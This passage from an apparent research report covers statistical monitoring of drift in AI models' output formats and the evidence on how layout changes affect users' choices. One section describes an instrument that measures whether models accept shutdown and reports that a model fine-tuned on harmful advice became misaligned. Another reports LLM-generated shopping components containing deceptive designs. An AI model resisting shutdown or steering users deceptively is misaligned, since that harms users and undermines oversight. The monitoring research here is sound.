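This sensitivity is only partly useful for measuring format. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which might not alter any layout, but it would miss a new version of the renderer that altered all of them. An auditor could still use a cheap hourly check to decide when to run the full panel. The method needs log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned and which an auditor using a consumer app would not see. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and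 colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by using prompts for which two or more first tokens are tied as the most likely. Even a small change to the model can break such a tie, so the output tokens are enough to detect it. This approach costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones.

Two other methods compare a service with a trusted copy of the model, so they cannot be used on closed assistants such as ChatGPT, but parts of them could be reused.

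In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues request one response per prompt from the service and rank it among many responses from their own copy of the model. If the two models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. This test detected more substitutions than MMD with the same number of queries. Zhu and colleagues also criticise trained classifiers for needing too many queries, which is a fair criticism of the classifier test too. An auditor of formats could use stored outputs instead of a copy of the model. For example, they could rank the width of the first card in an October answer among the first-card widths in 99 September answers to the same prompt.

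In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give the service and the trusted copy the same random seed, and more than 98 per cent of tokens then match exactly. To decide how much mismatch to tolerate, they pool results from several setups they consider acceptable, such as different types of chip, and flag only what falls outside that range. A format monitor could set its limits the same way, by pooling results from several ordinary days.

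### An instrument for disposition drift

Kaplan measures disposition, a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it accepts being shut down. His instrument's output includes the precision of its results, which is its most useful feature for a format monitor.

The null test estimates noise by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. Across 40 versions of two models, the two sets differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points on the self-interest questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Scoring 600 replies a second time gave the same label for 98.5 per cent of them. From such figures, Kaplan calculated that the AI scorer caused only 2–16 per cent of the variability in the self-interest comparisons.

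Kaplan asked most questions in six paraphrases written by a language model. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree, so he resampled whole questions to calculate the intervals. Treating the answers as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three. Treating ten answers to one prompt in a format panel as independent would also understate the variance.

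The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the instrument would detect 80 per cent of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for significance at the 5 per cent level plus 0.84 for 80 per cent power. With 30 questions on self-interest, the minimum ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. If a quarter of answers contain a table and the auditor has 1,000 independent answers from each of two months, the standard error of the change is 1.9 points and the minimum detectable drift is 5.4 points. Halving that minimum would take four times as many answers.

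When the instrument finds no drift, it reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90 per cent confidence interval. For example, one model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice had a bound of 3 points on self-interest, so a larger change was unlikely. The bound is more informative than "no significant change", which can mean that the sample was too small.

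That bound held only while the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model was 30 points less aligned than the version trained on correct advice. A format panel should therefore cover each reasoning setting that people use.

The instrument also scores each dimension separately. In the preliminary run, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while alignment on self-interest fell by about 18. On new questions, alignment on self-interest fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher retests the dimension that moved most, and an auditor who retests the format descriptor that moved most should expect the same.

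Gao and colleagues compared wording and Kaplan compared attitudes, so their figures for power and precision don't carry over to layouts. Kaplan also tested only two small models, with drift he induced himself, and did not fix his reference point for a negligible change before taking the measurements.

### Testing every week

If an auditor runs 52 independent weekly tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent. But weekly comparisons with the same reference sample are not quite independent. If that sample contains unusually few tables, every week will seem to have too many, so false alarms tend to come in runs.

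The Bonferroni correction still works here. Each week's p-value has to be at most 0.05/52, or about 0.00096, and a p-value that small requires at least 1,039 shuffles. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5 per cent, but the auditor needs about 2.2 times as many outputs each week to keep the same minimum detectable drift.

The auditor should keep comparing new outputs with those from the original reference period, because comparing each week only with the week before would miss slow drift. If the share of answers with tables rises by half a percentage point a week, no single weekly comparison is likely to detect it, but the share grows by 26 points in a year.

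A sequential test lets the auditor check the results as often as they like. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called testing by betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that old and new outputs differ. The bets are designed so that the stake can't grow on average if the outputs don't differ. The auditor raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this ever happening with an unchanged assistant is at most 5 per cent, however long the test runs.

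In an invented example, the auditor bets that tables have become more common. Each round compares one stored answer with one new answer to the same prompt. The stake is multiplied by 1.3 if only the new answer has a table, by 0.7 if only the old one does, and by 1 otherwise. Without drift, the first two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. If the share of answers with tables has risen from 25 to 40 per cent, those two outcomes have probabilities of 30 and 15 per cent, and the stake typically reaches 20 after about 120 pairs.

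Richter and colleagues train a small neural network on the earlier rounds to choose each bet. They used a toxicity score to test the method on language models whose safety training they had partly removed. Even for the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B, the test detected the change almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 samples. For unchanged models, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. Any format descriptor scaled to lie between 0 and 1 could replace the toxicity score, although nobody appears to have tried this.

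The guarantee requires a fresh pair of outputs in every round. Richter and colleagues can keep querying the original model, but an outside auditor usually can't once a company has updated its assistant. With 100 pairs a week, a year of monitoring would take 5,200 stored outputs from the reference period.

### Significance and size

A statistically significant change can be too small to matter. With 100,000 answers from each month, a rise in the share of tables from 25 to 25.5 per cent has a p-value of about 0.01. With 50 answers from each month, a rise from 24 to 40 per cent has a p-value of about 0.09. An auditor who reported only significance would flag the first change and ignore the second, so every report should give the size of the change with a confidence interval.

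The auditor can also build a tolerance into the test. Richter and colleagues divide each multiplier by e^ε, where ε sets how much change to allow, so the stake grows on average only if the change exceeds that amount. To allow a 5-point rise in the table example, ε is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. A rise from 25 to 40 per cent then takes about 290 pairs to detect instead of 120. The auditor can't choose the right tolerance from the statistics alone, because a 5-point rise in tables may be harmless, while the same rise in preselected paid warranties could cost people a lot of money.

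### Planting known changes

Before trusting a monitor, the auditor should test whether it detects known changes. For their benchmark, Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors made 58 altered versions of each of five models. The changes included fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights and deleting weights, with strengths increasing by powers of two. They compared each altered version with the original 1,000 times, and each original with itself 1,000 times.

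To test a format monitor, the auditor can edit stored outputs and run them through the whole monitor. A script could add a table to 1, 2, 4 or 8 per cent of answers, or widen the first card by increasing amounts. The accompanying table gives the expected detection rates for a simple comparison of the share of answers with tables, assuming 1,000 independent answers from each period and tables in a quarter of the originals.

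| Planted rise in table share | Detected by a single test at 5% | Detected after correcting for 52 weekly tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 point | 8% | 0.3% |
| 2 points | 18% | 1% |
| 4 points | 52% | 10% |
| 8 points | 98% | 74% |

If the real monitor detects far fewer changes than this, some part of the pipeline is probably losing information. If it detects far more, it may be picking up traces of the editing. The unedited pages should therefore go through the same script and be saved again unchanged. Kaplan used a similar control when he compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on correct advice, as well as with the original models.

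Changes made by editing pages can be tidier than real drift. For a more realistic trial, the auditor can add an instruction such as "use tables where possible" to some of the panel's prompts and mix the resulting answers with ordinary ones in known proportions. The trials should also include the changes that matter most, such as a swapped pair of options or a new default, even if they are hard to detect.

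Periods without a change show how often the monitor raises false alarms. Forty comparisons, as in Kaplan's null test, allow only a rough check. If the true false-alarm rate were 10 per cent, they would still produce two or fewer alarms about 22 per cent of the time. An outside auditor also can't be sure that a commercial assistant stayed the same during the control period. One solution is to run an open-weight model with a fixed component library on the auditor's machine and send it the same panel every week. If its formats appear to drift too, the most likely cause is a change in the monitor.

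### When the monitor itself changes

Kaplan argues that an AI judge doesn't have to be perfect to measure drift, because its biases cancel when it scores both the old and the new outputs. They cancel only if the judge stays the same. *MOSS*, a monitoring framework for search and recommendations, shows how much a small difference can matter. When its developers at the retailer Target revised the scoring instructions, the AUC for spotting poor recommendations fell from 0.87 to 0.83 for their judge, OpenAI's o3, and from 0.84 to 0.53 for GPT-5, barely better than guessing.

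*MOSS* stores a summary of every run, normally one every four hours, to guard against silent changes. It compares each run's mean score, on a scale of 1 to 10, with the average for the previous seven days. A fall of 1.5 points triggers a warning, and a fall of 2.5 points triggers a critical alert. A rise of 2 points also triggers an alert, because a sudden improvement is more likely to be a fault in the data than a real gain. A second check gives a warning if the seven-day average is at least 1 point below the 30-day average. Similar rules apply to the share of recommendations that score badly.

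Target's team chose these thresholds by judgement and has not measured how often they raise false alarms. The thresholds can also miss a slow decline. If the mean score fell by 0.08 points a day, or 2.4 points a month, the seven-day average would be only about 0.9 points below the 30-day average, and neither score check would trigger. Comparing recent scores with a fixed reference period would reveal the decline.

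In an invented example, a team uses a language model to judge whether recommendations steer the reader towards one option. The team can't tell from the history of scores alone whether the judge or the recommendations have changed. The design therefore relies on also rescoring a fixed set of examples from time to time. An auditor of formats can do the same with an archive of old outputs.

| Outputs | Date of labelling | Share labelled as steering |
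|---|---|---|
| September | September | 30% |
| September | October | 36% |
| October | October | 38% |

The apparent drift is 8 points, but 6 of them come from the labelling model, which now gives different labels to the same September outputs. Only the remaining 2 points could come from the assistant. The auditor should also compare the labels one by one, since changes in opposite directions can leave the overall share the same. At the rate Kaplan found, about three labels in 200 would change by chance, so ten changes would be a warning.

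The same check works for the rest of the monitor. A frozen encoder should give the archived outputs the same vectors as before, apart from rounding, and the browser should draw the archived pages the same way. The auditor has to store the pages' code, fonts and pictures so that they can be redrawn. A screenshot can't reveal a change in the browser, and a picture on someone else's server may disappear.

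An archive can reveal only errors that affect the formats it contains. If an update makes the labelling model worse at judging pages with sliders, and none of the September answers had sliders, rescoring the archive will show no change. When new formats appear, the auditor should add examples of them to the archive, with labels that people have checked.

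## When a change in format changes what people choose

A drift monitor can show that an assistant's formats have changed, but not whether people will choose differently because of it. Research on joint and separate evaluation gives the clearest reason to expect that some will. People see the options side by side in joint evaluation and see only one of them in separate evaluation. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee described preferences that reverse between the two. In his best-known example, one second-hand music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks like new, and another has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the like-new dictionary offered more.

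Hsee's explanation was that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another with 20,000, whereas anyone can judge a torn cover.

A generated interface may show options together in one answer and separately in the next. A table puts the battery life of three laptops in one row. A carousel shows one laptop at a time, which makes its battery life harder to judge than its looks. If an assistant moved from tables to carousels, more people might buy the better-looking laptop, even if both formats contained the same figures. We can't estimate how many from Hsee's experiments, because people in the separate groups saw only one dictionary, while someone using a carousel can swipe back and forth.

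### From shares to choices

Suppose an auditor cares about one choice, such as taking a paid warranty. The overall choice rate is the average of the rates under each format, weighted by how often each format appears. If the rate under each format stays the same, the overall rate changes only because the shares of the formats change:

change in choice rate ≈ Σ (change in format's share × effect of that format on choice),

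where the sum runs over all formats. A format's effect is the difference between its choice rate and the rate under some reference format. It doesn't matter which format is the reference, because the changes in share add up to zero.

For example, if 30 per cent of people take the warranty when they see paragraphs and 45 per cent when they see cards, cards raise the rate by 15 points. If cards then go from 5 to 7 per cent of answers, replacing paragraphs, the overall rate rises by 0.3 points, from 30.75 to 31.05 per cent.

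The table compares this with a much larger change to a format that hardly affects anyone. Both cases are invented.

| | Large change, weak effect | Small change, strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the format's share | 20 points | 2 points |
| Effect of the format on choice | 0.5 points | 15 points |
| Change in the choice rate | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Changed choices per million answers | 1,000 | 3,000 |

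The total variation distance is 0.20 in the left-hand case and 0.02 in the right-hand case, so the monitor would report ten times as much drift on the left, although that change has only a third of the effect on what people choose. The monitor might not report the right-hand change, because a test on 1,000 answers a month would usually miss a 2-point rise in a common format.

### Where the approximation fails

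The effects in the formula have to be causal. If people who see cards take the warranty more often because they were already planning to spend more, showing cards more often will not change what anyone buys.

An effect also has to apply to the requests that get the new format. Suppose carousels make people 15 points more likely to pick the first option when choosing a laptop, but have no effect when choosing a recipe. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the average effect is 7.5 points, and a 2-point rise in carousels should raise the overall rate of first-option choices by 0.15 points. But if all the new carousels are in laptop answers, the rise is 0.3 points, and if they are all in recipe answers, it is zero. Where the data allow, it is better to calculate the change separately for each kind of request and then average the results, weighted by how common each kind is.

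The effects can also change over time. A flashing "Best choice" badge may work well in its first month, then less well as people learn to ignore it. The formula also assumes that all outputs of a type have the same effect. If the "cards" type stays at 30 per cent while the first card gets wider, the formula predicts no change in choices, even if the wider card leads many people to choose differently.

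A net change of zero can hide real effects. If one format pushes 3,000 people towards the warranty and another pushes 3,000 away from it, the overall rate stays the same even though 6,000 people have chosen differently.

Nobody has yet measured a new format's effect, so its term in the sum is unknown, but the auditor can still put limits on it. If 30 per cent of people normally take the warranty and the new format makes up 2 per cent of answers, the overall rate can rise by at most 1.4 points, if everyone who sees the new format takes the warranty, and fall by at most 0.6 points, if nobody does. A high novelty score is therefore a reason to measure the format's effect, but it does not estimate that effect.

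### Bold text in a French arena

Recent evidence on format and preference comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Users send a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models.

They used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every language model a rating and predicts each vote from the difference between two ratings. They added the differences in formatting between the two answers:

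P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f),

where β is a model's rating, Δ_f is the difference between the answers in feature f, γ_f is the strength of that feature's association with winning, and σ is a function that turns the total into a probability. Because each model has its own rating, a feature doesn't get credit merely because strong models tend to use it.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other had 19.0 per cent higher odds of winning, after adjusting for headings, lists, emoji and code blocks. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 54 per cent. The increase in odds was 27.0 per cent when bold was the only formatting feature in the model, because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to have headings and lists. It fell to 11.0 per cent when Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length, vocabulary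 and other properties of the language. For lists, the increase was 6.6 per cent before that adjustment and no longer significant after it.

These are associations because nobody assigned the bold text at random. A model might put key terms in bold when it knows the subject well and write hedged, unformatted paragraphs when it doesn't. Its answers with more bold text would then win more often even if no reader noticed the bold. The ratings can't correct for this because they measure a model's average quality, not the quality of each answer. The data also have no user identifiers, so the analysis can't account for people who voted many times.

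Adjusting the ranking for formatting did not bring it closer to tests of capability, as it should have if bold text won votes purely by distracting people from quality. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw one with each of the seven capability benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because none of the differences was statistically significant and each benchmark covered only 10 to 38 of the models. But it leaves open the possibility that bold text often marks a better answer, or helps people find the important part of it.

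With all the adjustments, the association with bold was 15.8 per cent when people voted after one prompt and 3.1 per cent when they voted after two or more. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues may influence people less once they have seen more of how each model behaves. People who continue a conversation may instead have different questions or habits, and only an experiment could separate the two explanations. If the first is right, an auditor who measures a format's effect on single answers would overestimate its effect in long conversations.

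Votes for answers also don't measure which of the options in an answer people would choose. Someone can prefer the answer with more bold text and still buy the laptop they would have bought anyway.

### Liking a generated page

The same limit applies to the studies of generated interfaces. In the experiment by Leviathan and colleagues, raters preferred generated pages to markdown in 82.8 per cent of comparisons, preferred the markdown in 13.9 per cent, and were neutral in the rest. Two raters judged each result. The prompts were a random sample of 100, with 8 later excluded, from LMArena, a public site where people vote on models' answers. On a separate set of prompts that asked for information, raters preferred the generated pages in 90.5 per cent of comparisons.

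Google's system could search the web and generate images, so a page might contain facts and pictures that the markdown answer lacked. The preference is therefore for the content and format together.

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* reports a similar preference, but its size depended heavily on whose questions were being answered. On 100 prompts written by a model, annotators chose the generated interface over Claude 3.7's chat answers in 84 per cent of comparisons and over GPT-4o's in 69 per cent. The comparison with Claude somewhat favoured the generated interface, because the researchers had removed the interactive documents that Claude included in 26 per cent of its responses. When 76 people judged answers to 380 of their own typical queries, they preferred the generated interface in 50.8 per cent of cases and the chat answer in 41.1 per cent. This much smaller advantage is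 probably closer to what a deployed assistant's users would report.

The annotators' comments contain a hint of how a format could mislead. Among those who mentioned credibility or professionalism, 86.5 per cent preferred the generated interface. Many of them said both versions answered the question reasonably well, so the layout seems to have made similar advice look more authoritative. The researchers warn that polished pages may make people overconfident in outputs that contain errors, but they did not test this.

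Researchers need to measure whether people like a page separately from whether it misleads them. A reader may like a sorted table because it helps them find the cheapest mortgage, or like an elegant page that hides the fees. To detect the second case, a researcher needs a standard for a bad decision. They could include a mortgage that is worse than another on every attribute and count how many people choose it, or ask people, after they have decided, what the fees are. A preference rating can't replace either test, because people could rate the elegant page higher than the table.

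Ratings still matter for drift because developers train models on them, and a small amount of biased data can have a large effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, on about 72,000 pairs of answers with the target formatting removed. It preferred an answer with bold text to the same answer without it 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding pairs that favoured bold, equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, raised this to 88 per cent. They then trained Llama 3 8B using several such reward models. It used more bold text and lists than before in every case, even with the reward model that had no added pairs. A small preference among raters can therefore become a large change in an assistant's format distribution, whether or not the format helps anyone decide.

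### When the raters are models

Companies often use language models to rate answers because human raters are slow and expensive. But the models may choose different formats than readers would. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B chose it between 73 and 97 per cent of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53 per cent of the time, close to the human rate.

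The human comparison had only two annotators, Soumik himself and a volunteer, who agreed on just 53 per cent of the pairs, barely more than chance. Even if we treat their 60 verdicts as independent, the 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. Chance could explain the difference from the model at 73 per cent, but not from the one at 97. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and newer models may have different preferences.

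Soumik describes the gap as bias rather than a real advantage in readability. That is plausible for the models near 97 per cent, but two people can't establish what readers in general find useful. The models' preference for markdown was strongest for maths, factual questions and code, where headings and lists may well help, and weakest for creative writing.

If a company used judges like these to train an assistant, the assistant could drift towards structured formats that its users don't particularly want. Auditors also should not use such judges to estimate how a format affects people.

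### A case where format made no difference

Some changes of format probably have no effect worth measuring. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (2025), Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg-cooking machine until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. An optimisation program recommended settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude, which participants could then change. Each person cooked six eggs, with up to five attempts at each.

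Everyone did some of the tasks without an explanation of the recommendation. For the remaining tasks, the researchers randomly assigned each person an explanation in the form of a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. All three formats improved success and reduced the number of attempts. The choice of format made little difference to performance or to how well people thought they understood the system.

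This study randomised the format, so it is better evidence about cause than the arena votes, but it has limited power to rule out modest effects. If the groups were equal, each had 71 people. With one yes-or-no outcome per person and a success rate near 50 per cent, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more. Having six tasks per person improves on that, but not enough to rule out a difference of one or two points.

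The formats contained slightly different information. The rules and the text gave a range for each setting worth changing, while the bars showed how much each setting was likely to affect the result. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 write the text from the same output as the rules and checked it by hand, so comparing the text with the rules best isolates the effect of format.

The task also differed from shopping because it had a correct result, people found out after each attempt whether they had reached it, and none of the formats favoured a particular seller. Someone choosing a mortgage gets no such feedback and may never learn that another offer would have cost less. The finding therefore gives some reason to expect small effects when an assistant explains how to do something, but it is weak evidence about pages that present competing products.

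### Deceptive designs in shopping components

Formats that favour the seller are common in code that models write for shops. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used four models to generate 1,080 components of shopping sites, such as carts, search panels and membership forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 each made 15 kinds of component six times under each of three sets of instructions. Four annotators with backgrounds in interaction design looked for deceptive designs, meaning features that push users towards actions that benefit the company at the users' expense. A design counted only if at least two annotators agreed on it.

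| Instructions | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| No stated priority | 52.5% |
| Usability principles | 46.7% |
| Business goals, such as maximising sales | 68.3% |
| All | 55.8% |

The increase with business goals was statistically significant, but the decrease with usability principles was not. The kind of component mattered even more. All 72 banners for special offers had at least one deceptive design, compared with about 6 per cent of search panels. Some examples would clearly work against users, such as a form for cancelling a membership that offered only to pause it.

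Other results depend on a broad definition. The most frequent technique was using colour to encourage an action, such as a bright red button. The annotators relied partly on the models' explanations of their designs, for instance that red would create urgency and boost sales. Without that explanation, many people would consider the button ordinary. Forms that collected personal information without a privacy notice also counted, although a real site might show the notice elsewhere on the page. An auditor with a narrower definition would report lower rates from the same components.

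Chen and colleagues did not test the designs on users, so their study provides the change in share for the formula but not the effect on choice. The business instructions raised the share of deceptive components by 15.8 percentage points. If each additional deceptive component changed the choice of 2 in 100 people who saw it, the choice rate would move by about 0.3 points. At 20 in 100, it would move by about 3 points. There is no evidence in the study for choosing either figure, and a red button and a missing cancel option surely have different effects.

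The study by Chen and colleagues identifies business goals in the system instructions as a plausible cause of consequential drift. These goals were nine short rules that a company could add without changing the model. The researchers also tested possible remedies, using instructions that warned against deception or listed human values such as privacy and autonomy. On a smaller set of components, the rate fell from 54.2 to 38.9 per cent with the list of values, but the differences between the instructions were not statistically significant overall.

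### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomises the format of a generated interface while keeping the facts the same and recording which option people choose. An experiment that did all three would measure the effects that go into the formula.

The auditor could start with a file of facts about several laptops and have a program turn it into two pages, perhaps a table and a carousel. Each participant would see one of the pages, chosen at random, and pick a laptop. To make the choice matter, a few participants could receive the laptop they picked. The effect of the carousel is the difference between the two groups in the share who pick a given option, such as the first or the most expensive. The auditor should count everyone assigned to a page, including people who gave up, because leaving out those who quit in confusion would make a confusing format look better.

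The experiment has to cover many sets of laptops and several kinds of product, since one set might have an unusually attractive first option. It could also include a laptop that is worse than another in every respect, to show whether a format leads people to make more mistakes as well as changing their tastes.

The smaller the effect, the more people a trial needs to detect it. If about 30 per cent of people pick the option in question, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point effect takes about 150 people per group, while a 0.5-point effect takes about 130,000 per group. An outside auditor could run the smaller trial, but only a company with live traffic could run the larger one. The smaller trial is enough to detect large effects, and the formats that have them matter most among formats with a small share.

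Existing work offers ways to create the pairs. To test preference models, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a feature such as bold text and removed only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5 per cent of the bold pairs. The auditor could show the same pairs to people. For A2UI, the auditor could keep the values in a message and replace the components that display them. Zilinskas and colleagues propose that arenas should randomly vary the formatting of answers with identical content, which would test their result about bold text.

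### Keeping the information the same

Removing bold text leaves every word in place, but larger layout changes usually affect what the reader learns. A table has room for price, weight and battery life, while a small card may have room only for price and weight. If the auditor adds battery life to the card, the information is the same, but the card no longer resembles what the assistant produces. If the auditor leaves it out, any difference in choices could come from the missing fact rather than the format.

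One solution is to test all four combinations. The invented results below give the share of people who choose the laptop with the longest battery life.

| | Battery life included | Battery life left out |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 50% | 38% |
| Cards | 44% | 35% |

Suppose the assistant has moved from tables with battery life to cards without it. The total effect is a fall of 15 points, but there is no single correct way to divide it between the change in layout and the loss of information. If we change the layout first, the layout accounts for 6 points and removing battery life accounts for 9. If we remove battery life first, its removal accounts for 12 points and the layout for 3. The auditor can report both results, or average them to get 4.5 points for layout and 10.5 for information.

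The total is the right figure for predicting what users will do, because they see the layout and the selection of facts together. The separate figures are more useful for deciding what to fix. In this example, restoring battery life to the cards would recover 9 of the 15 points, while going back to tables that still omit battery life would recover only 3.

Two pages can also contain the same facts without making them equally easy to find. If the warranty's price is next to the button on one page and behind a link on the other, fewer people will read it on the second. The auditor has to decide in advance whether "the same information" means that the facts are somewhere on the page, that they are visible without a click, or that people can recall them afterwards. The last definition is the strictest, and using it would exclude from the trial one of the main ways format affects choice.

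Identical wording may not be enough to keep the information equal between a side-by-side layout and a carousel. Hsee's smaller dictionary has 10,000 entries in either format, but most readers can tell that this is low only when they see the larger dictionary beside it. A carousel could make up for this by adding the line "fewer entries than most music dictionaries". The auditor would then be adding a fact to one format, and someone would have to decide which other comparisons to add.
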